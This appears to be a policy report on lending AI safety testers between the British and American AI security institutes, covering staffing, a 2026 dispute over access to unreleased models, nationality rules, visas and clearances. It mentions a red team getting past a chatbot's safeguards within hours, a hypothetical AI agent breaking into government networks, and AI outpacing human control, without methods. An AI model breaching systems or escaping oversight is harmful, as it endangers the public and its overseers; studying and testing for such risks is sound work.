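One person is about 1% of the UK institute's technical staff, but an emergency would need a particular kind of specialist. UK AISI lists seven examples of its research areas, including cyber misuse, safeguards and the control of misaligned systems. If 100 technical staff were spread evenly across seven areas, each would have about 14 people. Groups working on a single problem can be smaller. For example, The New York Times watched four experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax.

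| Group | Assumed size | Share lost if one person leaves | Share lost if two leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UK technical staff | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| Average UK research area | 14 | 7% | 14% |
| UK group working on one problem | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| All US staff, at the rough ceiling | 40 | 2.5% | 5% |
| US specialist team, if a quarter of that staff | 10 | 10% | 20% |

These shares apply only while the person is away. Over a full year, a three-month loan would take up just under 2% of an average British research area's working time, or 3.5% if two people went. The team would also lose some time to handing over work before the loan and catching up after it. An institute with over 100 technical staff can absorb that in a normal quarter, but a group of four that loses two people may have to stop testing.

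The host will also want the people the home institute most needs. One example is Xander Davies, an American who leads the UK institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. The New York Times reported that the team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Someone with that experience could be useful to a host within days, but the rest of the red team would have to work without its leader.

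Hiring a temporary replacement would be hard because the institute pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not plan to stay long. A tester who spends three months of a two-year stint in Washington gives the UK institute only 21 months of work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They also suggest that running fewer tests before release would free up capacity, some of which could go towards secondments.

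### An emergency in both countries at once

Lending staff disrupts the lender least when only the borrower has an emergency. If an AI agent broke into a US agency's systems but Britain was unaffected, the UK institute could postpone some research and send a cyber specialist. But people in both countries use the same American models, so a dangerous fault in one model would probably cause trouble in both countries at about the same time. British ministers would then want help from the same specialist the US was asking to borrow.

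Britain needed its own cyber experts in late November 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If Washington had asked for a cyber tester that week, the institute would have had good reason to refuse, even if another British agency was leading the response.

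Moving someone during an emergency also wastes time. Suppose the emergency lasts four weeks and the expert needs one week to travel, get a login and learn the host's systems. The home institute loses four weeks of work and the host gains three. For the two countries together to benefit, the expert's work must be worth at least a third more per week abroad than at home. If setting up takes two weeks, it must be worth at least twice as much.

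When both countries face the same fault, they need only one explanation of it, and the evidence may be on computers in the United States that British staff cannot access from London. Sending one specialist there could then be the quickest way to help Britain too, provided that the specialist is allowed to report back. Without that permission, the UK institute would be giving up a specialist it can hardly spare and getting very little in return.

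The US institute has less room for such a choice. In May 2026 it added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. If several companies' models shared a fault, the institute could have work from all five at once. A British tester would bring experienced help, but an American colleague would have to set tasks, explain the systems and check the results.

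### Who could sign and host in Washington?

Chris Fall became director of the US institute in April 2026 and resigned in July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had been interim from the outset, so Fall's departure may have been less abrupt than it looked. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the resignation left the institute without a permanent head at what Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called a delicate moment for American technology policy.

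Fall had also shared control of the institute with two White House officials: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited them to co-manage it at about the time Fall took over, according to an account by The Information that Reuters relayed on 12 October. The account also described a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The Associated Press said in November that the institute's officials were to report informally to a White House office, which suggests that at least part of the plan went ahead.

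Three people would be a large loss to an institute of at most a few dozen, especially if they were the ones who dealt with foreign partners. Their departure would also make it harder for the UK institute to know whose approval it needed. Raman can presumably sign an agreement for a guest researcher at NIST, and may have more authority over NIST's buildings and computers than Fall did. But a British official would be unwise to treat that signature as final if Kratsios or Cairncross could later object. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy, which added another possible decision-maker.

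The new arrangement could make an urgent secondment faster to approve, though probably harder to run. In a severe emergency, officials close to the president could quickly settle a question that might otherwise pass slowly between NIST and the Commerce Department. But a secondee needs a manager for the whole posting. If that manager moved to the White House in the second week, the secondee might be left at NIST without clear tasks.

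The British side has also been disrupted. In July the House of Lords questioned the government about abolishing DSIT, the institute's parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Adam Beaumont was the institute's interim director in May, but Henry de Zoete was director by September. On 23 September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the new role for Leung, the institute's former chief technology officer, who also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Both institutes may have lost personal contacts that would speed up a staff loan, although the British one at least has a director who can answer a request.

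### The September 2026 dispute over new models

Until that summer the UK institute had better access to American models than any other foreign government body. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). In August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters' Paul Sandle that the institute saw almost every Western frontier model before deployment. He said no country except the United States had similar access.

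By then the US government had already interfered with foreign access once. In June Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department directive that Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called "rare". This was probably what Bloomberg later described as a block on releasing Anthropic's latest models to any foreign national. A similar order that covered government testers could keep a British secondee from using a model even while working inside the US institute.

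The September dispute began with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not give to the UK institute. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners "as quickly as possible". De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. AJ Bell recounted that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the House of Commons about the *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld it.

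On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

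The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Cairncross, who runs that office, is also one of the two officials Lutnick had invited to co-manage the US institute. So a proposal to place a British tester at the US institute could well need approval from the official whose office had tried to delay British testing.

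Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the American government made the request to ensure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A senior official also told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The first reason makes sense for models that are good at finding security flaws, because a government with early access can repair its own systems before attackers get the same tool. It does not explain why British testers would make American systems less safe, unless officials feared a leak. The claim of a consistent policy is harder to reconcile with events in April, when the UK institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Perhaps American agencies had always gone first,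 British testers had followed soon afterwards, and only the length of the wait changed in September.

Narayan made the British government's case for access in August, before the dispute, telling Reuters that early testing gave Britain insight into frontier AI development and that the government's priority was protecting the public. Delayed access weakens both benefits. Once a model is public, British testers can presumably use it like any other customer, but they can no longer warn the developer before release.

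On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says Narayan had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes. It restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House did not publicly explain the change, and Trump's representatives did not immediately answer questions for *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The story called the change a sign of a softer stance on international AI safety.

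Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report. It is unclear whether OpenAI complied. Butcher describes an order to stop sharing models, but Reuters and Politico describe a request. The difference matters little if companies that depend on the US government's goodwill treat a request as an order.

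### Britain's other partners

Britain had begun looking for more partners well before September. In late April Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Many countries had become interested in the institute's methods after its evaluation of Mythos. Kendall said this work did not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. Agreements with Australia in May and Canada in October fit the same approach.

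Kendall announced the middle-power plan when British access to American models was at its best, which suggests the plan was not retaliation. But Britain already had some reason to hedge. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that it was "not clear whether and on what terms" Britain would have access to the most advanced AI.

These partnerships could also require the same few testers that Washington needs. A specialist helping to set up an institute in Canberra is unavailable for an American emergency. In return, Britain's partners may be able to fill in for its staff, although most have less experience with unreleased American models.

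### Has trust weakened?

The institutes seem to have stayed on good terms, and in July 2026 they published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The September request set an order for testing and did not permanently ban British testing. The White House had also asked OpenAI in June to limit a release, so Britain was not its only target. A British minister got the decision reversed within weeks, and later in October the Cabinet Office said the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with the US government.

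Even so, the dispute showed that an agreement between the institutes does not bind the White House. The Technology Prosperity Deal, signed a year earlier, had promised a closer partnership between them, and British testers still lost access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the UK institute can no longer count on privileged access. The June directive supports their conclusion, because it means Washington restricted foreign access twice in four months.

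The two governments also disagree about regulation. Burnham told the parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could advance faster than humans can control it, and called for a G20 deal in 2027, when Britain will hold the group's presidency. The UK institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the danger as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with ever less human involvement. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, though in October his AI task force said they must report security incidents.

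Two teams of engineers can work together even when their governments disagree about treaties. There is no sign that British testing was blocked again between the October reversal and early December. The professional relationship is probably sound, but British officials have less reason than in early 2026 to assume that the White House will support it. This is a serious weakness for an urgent staff loan, because winning over the White House takes time. A 17-day disagreement would use up more than half of the four weeks defined here as short notice.

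The US government would find it easier to accept sending a tester to London than hosting a British one. A British tester inside the US institute might see a new model before American agencies had finished their review, which the White House tried to prevent in September. An American tester in London would be less of a problem, since that person would already be working for the US government. But the US institute has far fewer staff than the UK institute, so it would find it harder to spare someone.

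## Who may work inside each institute?

The US institute hires only American citizens, but it can host a British tester as a guest researcher who stays on the British payroll. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, so an American tester's citizenship should rarely be an obstacle there. Most nationality rules don't apply to secondees, because the host institute doesn't hire them. In practice, visas and the rules on access to buildings, computers and unreleased models limit secondments. The US Commerce Department normally requires 30 days' notice of a foreign guest, which is two days longer than the four weeks this report treats as short notice.

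### The American citizenship rule

The US institute requires its employees to be US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026. None of the institute's six teams was hiring at the time.

The general federal rule comes from *Executive Order 11935* (Ford, 1976), which barred agencies from appointing anyone but US citizens and nationals to the competitive service, the large part of the civil service that recruits through open competition. (Nationals who are not citizens come mainly from American Samoa.) Guidance from about 2013 on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, listed two further restrictions: immigration law and a yearly ban on paying people from many foreign countries.

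Ford's order has exceptions. According to the Department of Commerce (2023), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, can approve a non-citizen for a competitive post when the service needs that person, or for some temporary appointments. The department can also hire non-citizens into the excepted service, which covers jobs outside the normal competitive process, if they satisfy immigration law and the limits on pay.

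Congress limits which non-citizens federal agencies may pay through its annual spending acts. OPM's *Federal Employment of Non-Citizens* quotes the act for 2000. Acts of that period exempted nationals of allied countries and emergency field jobs of up to 60 days. But Congress can change the wording every year, so a lawyer would have to check the current act before NIST put a British citizen on its payroll.

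The US institute's rule is stricter than the federal ones, since its careers page lists no exceptions for employees. NIST could presumably relax it for an outstanding recruit, but seeking an exception would be a slow way to borrow another government's employee for three months.

### The British rules and reserved posts

The UK institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Applicants for other roles must meet the civil service nationality rules.

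Under those rules, most Americans are "aliens". The Cabinet Office's *Annex A* (2023) uses the word for anyone who is not a British, Commonwealth or Irish citizen or a British protected person. The law generally bars aliens from the civil service, with exceptions in the Aliens' Employment Act 1955. Some European and Turkish nationals with rights to live in Britain are eligible. An American without another eligible nationality or a family connection would normally need an aliens' certificate.

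A department can issue a certificate for one person if no suitably qualified UK national is available, or if the person has exceptional qualifications. It can also issue one for a whole type of job when qualified UK nationals are in short supply. The Minister for the Civil Service must consent in both cases, and a certificate lasts five years. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality, probably because a certificate covers its technical jobs. The Cabinet Office gives Parliament a list of certificates every year, which should show whether this certificate exists.

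The institute's recruitment page lists indefinite leave to remain, Britain's permanent residence status, as a way to qualify for non-technical roles. But under the Cabinet Office's rules, that status appears to help only people with certain nationalities, so an American who has it may still need a certificate.

Certificates cannot be used for reserved posts, which only UK nationals may hold. Every post in MI5, MI6 and GCHQ is reserved. Ministers can reserve some other posts if the holder needs a special allegiance to the Crown, for instance because the work involves intelligence or information that could damage national security. About a quarter of civil service posts are reserved, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment*. The UK institute works closely with defence and intelligence bodies, so it may well have some reserved posts.

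The government last revised these rules in August 2023, and they still apply. In March, Cabinet Office minister Satvir Kaur told MPs that civil service applicants must meet the existing nationality rules, as Hansard's *Civil Service Visa Sponsorship* (2026) records. In April a Home Office minister confirmed that departments can still reserve posts for UK nationals, according to Parallel Parliament's *Immigration* (2026).

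### Do these rules cover a secondee?

Nationality rules probably do not bar secondees in either country. Ford's order restricts federal appointments and the spending acts restrict federal pay, and a British secondee at NIST would have neither. The Commerce Department has separate rules for foreign guests, whom it defines as non-federal employees. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest researcher arrangements separately from federal hiring as ways to work with the US institute.

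The British rules also concern recruitment and appointment, and an American on detail would still work for NIST. According to the UK institute's recruitment page, benefits may differ for people on secondment, so the institute evidently expects some secondees. But British departments make pre-appointment checks on people seconded from outside, and a cautious department might check nationality too. In that case, the institute could presumably fill a technical role using whatever permission it relies on to hire foreigners.

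A reserved post would be harder for a secondee to get. A minister who has reserved a job because it requires allegiance to the Crown is unlikely to give it to someone on a foreign government's payroll, even if the rules allow it. Security clearance requirements could also rule out some secondees who meet the nationality rules.

### How the guest researcher route works

NIST regularly hosts outsiders. Its two main campuses have about 3,400 employees and 4,100 visiting associates, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Several hundred of these people are not US citizens.

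NIST's *Foreign Guest Researcher Program* lets foreign researchers keep their jobs and salaries at home, including jobs at government laboratories. This description should fit a UK institute tester reasonably well. The Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management Program* (2021), an order that covers all the department's agencies, sets most of the security requirements. Combined with NIST's own procedures, the process is roughly this:

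1. The tester finds a NIST researcher who wants to collaborate. A US citizen on the department's staff, usually the same person, becomes the sponsor and takes responsibility for security during the stay.
2. The host describes the project, its benefit to NIST, and the guest's employer, funding and past affiliations. NIST's research security team reviews the answers.
3. A senior official endorses the request. The sponsor sends it to the local security office at least 30 calendar days before the guest needs access.
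4. The government takes the guest's fingerprints and checks FBI, immigration and terrorist-screening records.
5. The guest arrives, signs an agreement with NIST, and accepts the security conditions in writing within three days.
6. The guest gets a badge. NIST decides separately which computer systems the guest may use.

The guest agreement seems to be the simplest part. A NIST template includes the guest's home organisation and sponsor, and under an old NIST checklist, foreign guests sign the agreement after an entrance briefing.

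The research security review could take longer. *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025) describes a process based on NIST's own. A team with experts in science, international affairs, export controls, computer security and counter-intelligence weighs the benefits of hosting the guest against the risks. It can approve the request, approve it with conditions, or object. Senior leaders, lawyers and the intelligence agencies may help decide whether to confirm an objection. The team should meet at least every two weeks, so a request that just missed a meeting could wait for half of the short-notice period unless members dealt with it separately.

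The review suits ordinary science better than model testing, because the host must explain how the results will become public and much of the US institute's work on unreleased models is confidential. The framework also treats AI as a technology that rival states want to acquire, which may raise the assessed risk. Even so, a British civil servant with no ties to a country of concern should be a fairly easy case, since their employer is an allied government.

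At the US institute, getting access to a model may be harder than getting into the building, and a secondee may need separate permission for it. Sponsors must take reasonable steps to keep foreign guests away from proprietary and other non-public information, unless its owner or originator agrees in writing. For an unreleased model, that agreement would presumably have to come from the developer. NIST may also need an export licence before it shows a foreigner some kinds of technology or source code, even inside the United States.

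A three-month guest might need an escort. The department issues its standard identity card for foreign guests only to people who need access for more than 179 days, and gives others a temporary badge. Guests with identity credentials can move around their own work area alone during business hours, but it is unclear whether a temporary badge is enough. If it isn't, an American colleague would have to accompany or watch the secondee all day, which would burden such a small institute.

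#### Shorter stays and remote work

Someone who needs access for no more than 14 days in any 12 months counts as a visitor rather than a guest, which is quicker to arrange. The order requires one full business day's notice of a visitor, and the Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management* gives the period as 24 hours. Visitors normally need an escort throughout, but a British tester could spend two weeks helping the Americans interpret odd results if the owner of the material agreed.

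Remote work can use up the 14 days, because time on site, time spent on the department's internal projects and time with access to its non-public systems all count towards the same total. A tester who had access to a NIST system from London for ten days would have four left. Work that the UK institute does in Britain under a memorandum does not count as taking part in a departmental project, so the two institutes could divide a test between them, as they did in 2024, without using anyone's allowance.

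The institutes could also send a tester as a visitor while the guest application was pending. A visit that started two days after the request would have to end on day 15, and under the normal notice period the tester could not return as a guest until day 30. NIST's director can ask the department's security director in writing to waive parts of the order, which might close that gap in an emergency.

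The tester's nationality could also matter, because the UK institute hires from many countries. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, would need no US visa and would not count as a foreign national under the order. But NIST also reviews its American guests, and would presumably ask about Davies's work for a foreign government. A Chinese citizen from the same team would need an in-person review, since Strouse and colleagues list China among the main sources of economic espionage.

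### The 2026 dispute over foreign researchers

In early 2026 NIST seemed to be making this route much narrower. Researchers heard in January that non-citizens could stay for only three years, counting time they had already spent there. Several researchers told Physics Today that James Kushmerick, who directs one of NIST's laboratories, confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February. NIST would start in March by reviewing people from countries it considered high-risk, such as China and Russia. It would review British researchers last, along with Australians, Canadians and New Zealanders, and finish before 2027. Staff had seen nothing in writing, but some foreign researchers learned that their permission to work there would now end on 31 March.

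On 19 February, members of Congress Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney demanded an explanation in a letter to Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for any written policy, an account of how NIST had developed it, and details of any appeals process. They also told NIST to stop until Congress could consider the changes. Burkhardt missed their deadline of 25 February.

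On 6 March Burkhardt told staff in an email that NIST had no explicit ban on researchers from any country, "nor any mandated time limit or cap", as Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported. The outlet's sources said the 31 March deadline no longer applied, but NIST had not restored the agreements it had already shortened. Burkhardt added that NIST was still reviewing its security procedures, so new limits remained possible. On 5 March Arvind Raman, then the nominee for director, had told senators that NIST should have access to the best talent, with suitable safeguards.

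The route now appears to be open. On its programme page, updated on 27 October 2026, NIST invites foreign researchers to take part and gives no maximum stay. A three-year cap would not have affected a three-month loan.

The more important part of the dispute for secondments was a reported requirement that NIST's director personally approve each foreign researcher's agreement. It is unclear whether NIST kept this requirement. If it did, Raman would now have to approve each agreement. That might help in an emergency, because Raman also became acting head of the US institute in July and could presumably address both offices' concerns at once. But many foreign researchers found the episode unsettling enough to look for work elsewhere, and a British manager might reasonably want written assurance of a posting's length before sending anyone.

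### Permission to enter and work

A secondee also needs a visa that permits the work. Each country has several possible routes, but most fit a visit or liaison posting better than a secondment.

| Direction | Route | What it is mainly for | Fit with a secondment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK to US | Business visit, usually without a visa for British citizens | Meetings and consultation for up to 90 days | Poor |
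| UK to US | A-2 visa | Foreign officials on government duty | Uncertain; better for a liaison officer |
| UK to US | J-1 visa | Exchange visitors, including researchers | Good |
| US to UK | Standard visit | Meetings and other permitted activities for up to six months | Poor |
| US to UK | Government Authorised Exchange visa | Approved schemes for training, research and work experience | Probably good |
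| US to UK | International Agreement visa | Certain employees of foreign governments and international organisations | Uncertain |
| US to UK | Secondment Worker visa | Staff sent to Britain under a very large commercial contract | Poor |

British officials may need an A visa rather than the usual online travel authorisation, even for a short trip to the US. The State Department generally expects foreign officials to get one when they travel on their government's business. A liaison officer fits this category easily, but a secondee who takes daily instructions from NIST fits it less well, because the work is partly for the American government.

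NIST's guest researcher programme supports the J-1 visa instead. NIST and the State Department review the purpose, funding and length of the stay, and the tester then applies at a US embassy. Since 15 September 2026 the government has admitted J-1 holders for a fixed period of at most four years (McKenzie and Taylor 2026, *FYI science policy news*), which is ample time for a secondment.

The J-1 visa could put testers off, because people whose own government pays for their exchange may have to live in their home country for two years before they can get permanent residence or certain work visas in the US. A tester who hoped to join a Californian AI company soon after the exchange might turn down the posting, or ask the two governments to find another visa.

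For an American coming to London, the Government Authorised Exchange visa looks the most suitable. It needs a licensed sponsor, which can be a government department. The International Agreement visa is for people whose work in Britain is covered by international law or a treaty, so the non-binding 2024 memorandum would probably not be enough. The Secondment Worker visa is for business contracts. The Home Office's *Explanatory memorandum to the statement of changes in the Immigration Rules* (2026) reduced the time an applicant must have worked for the overseas employer from 12 months to six, but the visa is still unsuitable for staff loans between governments.

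The UK institute's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office could delay visa sponsorship. Kaur told MPs that each department is responsible for following the sponsorship rules. The institute's recruitment page offers to sponsor visas but still describes the institute as part of DSIT, so the offer may date from before the move. Officials should check that the Cabinet Office has a licence for the exchange route, since a licence to sponsor ordinary skilled workers does not automatically cover it.

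British visa times are fairly predictable. The Home Office has usually aimed to decide work visa applications from abroad within three weeks. Where faster services are available, applicants can pay for a decision within five working days or by the end of the next working day. The sponsor must issue a certificate before the worker applies, and these periods begin only once the worker has applied and proved their identity.

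The United States offers no similar guarantee. J-1 applicants normally need an interview, and the wait for one can change from week to week, although embassies can bring appointments forward for urgent travel. Applicants for A visas usually don't need an interview, so they may get an answer sooner. Testers cannot keep a J-1 visa ready for an emergency, because NIST must prepare the paperwork for a particular programme with start and end dates.

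## What security clearance would a lent expert need?

A lent expert could do much of either institute's ordinary testing without a security clearance, but would probably need a high-level one to help the Americans with a cyber emergency. Neither country automatically accepts the other's clearances, so the home government has to vouch for its official, and the host government then decides what that person may see. An expert who already holds the right clearance has a reasonable chance of being approved at short notice, but one who doesn't has almost no chance, since even the British check for secret material takes about six weeks. The expert may also need permission from an unreleased model's developer to work with it.

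### Open, confidential and classified work

Testing a public model with public tools requires the least vetting. An American engineer in London who ran the UK institute's Inspect software on a Chinese model that anyone can download would need to pass only the basic British check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). According to the British government's guidance, *National security vetting*, the BPSS covers identity, the right to work in Britain, employment history and unspent criminal convictions. It is not a clearance, and everyone with any access to government assets needs it, including temporary staff. A British engineer at NIST would instead go through the fingerprint and records checks for foreign guests.

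The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* notice, for engineers who want to work on controlling AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour, requires only the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) before appointment. It states a "strong preference" for people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check, the next level up. Some jobs need higher clearance, which the institute specifies in the individual advert.

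Unreleased models are usually confidential rather than classified. Governments classify information whose disclosure could damage national security, whereas companies use contracts to keep models confidential and protect their business. A tester may therefore be allowed to use an unreleased model without any clearance, and even top secret clearance does not guarantee access. The AI Security Institute offers recruits access to several models before release, and not all of its roles require vetting, according to its *Careers* page.

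Some confidential models are more sensitive than others. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, explains that developers often give the US institute versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. These versions may answer dangerous questions that the public ones would refuse, so a company could reasonably be more selective about who uses them, even if no government has classified them.

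Work becomes classified mainly when testers combine a model with government secrets. Suppose a model proposes a way into a power company's network, and an American analyst recognises the method from intelligence about a foreign hacking group. The model's answer is not secret, but the analyst's comparison would reveal what the intelligence agencies know. A British tester without the right clearance could help produce the answer but could not take part in the comparison.

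### How much of the American work is classified?

The US institute leads unclassified evaluations. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations in total, but NIST has not said how many involved classified material. The latest agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part. The institute evidently expects at least some future tests to involve classified material.

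The clearest sign of what clearance a lent expert would need is a cyber job at the US institute that NIST advertised in 2026. Applicants had to hold a current TS/SCI clearance already, because the work needed "immediate access to classified intelligence". TS stands for top secret, and SCI for sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that agencies restrict further to named groups. The successful applicant would compare models' hacking abilities with real adversaries' methods and brief senior officials on the results.

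One advert does not show that the whole cyber team needs this clearance. Someone who builds test networks or reads records of a model's behaviour may rarely need intelligence reports. A British secondee could do those tasks while a cleared American handled the comparison with real attacks. This would be less efficient than having one person do both, but would avoid the hardest clearance problem.

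Secret material has played a larger role since June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", while NIST has only a consulting role. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key part in the programme.

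The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. A British tester without access to the classified benchmark might not know which result had alarmed the Americans, or how close the model had come to the threshold. That would make it hard to judge whether the test was faulty, and getting that judgment is one of the main reasons for borrowing an expert.

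More of the work would probably be classified in an emergency than in a routine test. If an AI agent broke into a US government network, records of the attack could reveal weaknesses the government had not yet fixed. Biological and chemical emergencies could raise similar problems. But a fault that made a commercial model ignore instructions might involve no secrets except the company's.

The British cyber team handles some secret material too. The AI Security Institute's advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed on 30 August 2026, required the successful candidate to pass a Security Check (SC), the British clearance for regular access to secret material. The job was to organise research rather than test models, but the manager would work closely with the testers and with partners in the British and American governments. Unlike the American job,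 it was open to people without a clearance, and the institute offered to sponsor them.

### British clearances

Britain's main clearance levels differ in the access they give and in how closely officials check a person's background. In the table, the access details come from the government's guidance, the residence periods from the UK institute's recruitment pages, and the times from *Security Clearances*, an article on the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs.

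| Level | Main access | Usual UK residence | Vetting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS (not a clearance) | Official material; secret material only in exceptional cases, under supervision | None stated | None stated |
| Counter Terrorist Check | Some sensitive sites, people at risk, and information useful to terrorists | At least 2 years | None stated |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to secret material; occasional supervised access to top secret material | At least 2 years on the careers page; 5 in the cyber advert | About 6 weeks on average |
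| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to top secret material, and any access to top secret codeword material | At least 10 years | Up to 9 months |

For SC, officials check a person's credit history, full criminal record and any records held by MI5, the domestic security service. DV adds a full review of the person's finances, a detailed interview with a trained investigator, and interviews with referees. An enhanced version of SC falls between the two and is used for certain roles, such as those that involve secret codeword material. Codeword material is roughly the British counterpart of American compartmented intelligence, so a tester who needed the equivalent of TS/SCI would probably need DV.

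The institute's careers page says that SC usually requires two or more years of recent residence, but its cyber advert asks for five years "normally". The government's guidance on clearance levels gives no figure. Both of the institute's statements allow exceptions, so two years may be the least that vetting officials will usually consider and five the period they prefer. Five years is the safer assumption for an urgent loan because it comes from a recent advert for a particular post in the cyber team.

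The difference affects people who moved to Britain to join the institute. A researcher who arrived when it opened in November 2023 had three years of residence by November 2026. That is enough for SC according to the careers page, but two years short of the advert's requirement. The same researcher would not reach ten years, the usual minimum for DV, until November 2033.

The vetting times are also approximate. Security Cleared Jobs attributes the six-week average for SC to the Ministry of Justice, counting from when the applicant completes the form. UK Security Vetting, the government agency that runs the checks, tells applicants that times vary and that its helpdesk cannot give exact ones. A simple case might take less than six weeks, but it would be unwise to plan a loan on that assumption.

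The UK institute could avoid the wait by having a few likely secondees vetted before an emergency. The department responsible for a post decides which clearance it needs, so the institute might first have to define an emergency role that requires SC or DV. The Cabinet Office requires a formal review of most SC clearances after ten years and of DV clearances after seven. Either clearance would outlast the two or three years a tester might spend at the institute.

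### American clearances

American clearances have three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires additional permission from the agency responsible for the compartment. Vetting for a top secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025, though simple cases could be much quicker and the average may have changed since. NIST avoided this delay by accepting only applicants who already had a top secret clearance with SCI access (TS/SCI).

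An American tester who held that clearance would be one of the easiest people to lend. The US government could certify it to Britain, and the tester would not need years of British residence because the US would already have vetted them. But the US institute's staff who have both a clearance and experience testing frontier models are likely to be the busiest.

A secondee who already has a clearance at home usually does not have to wait for vetting in either country. The host government relies on the home government's assurance that it has investigated the secondee, and does not repeat the investigation.

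### Why a clearance does not simply transfer

A British Developed Vetting (DV) clearance does not entitle its holder to read classified material in Washington. A clearance is one government's judgement that it can trust a person with its own secrets, and it rests on police, financial and security records that a foreign government usually cannot check. The home government can also withdraw it at any time, for example because of new debts or an undeclared relationship, and the host might not find out.

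A 1961 General Security Agreement covers classified information shared between Britain and the United States. Broadly, each government promises to protect the other's information about as well as the other does, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass it to a third country without permission. The agreement lets them share secrets but does not oblige either to share any particular one. It is separate from the 2024 memorandum.

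For a British tester going to the US institute, the process would be roughly this:

1. The US institute describes the job, including the highest classification involved, the buildings and computer systems, and the dates.
2. The British department's security staff confirm that the tester's clearance is current and high enough. If it isn't, the process stops until the tester has been through vetting.
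3. The British government sends a visit request through an official channel, usually its embassy in Washington. The request includes a security assurance, which is a formal statement of the person's identity, nationality, clearance level and expiry date.
4. American security officials match the British clearance to an American level. SC corresponds roughly to secret and DV to top secret.
5. Foreign disclosure officials decide which classified information the United States may show to a representative of the British government.
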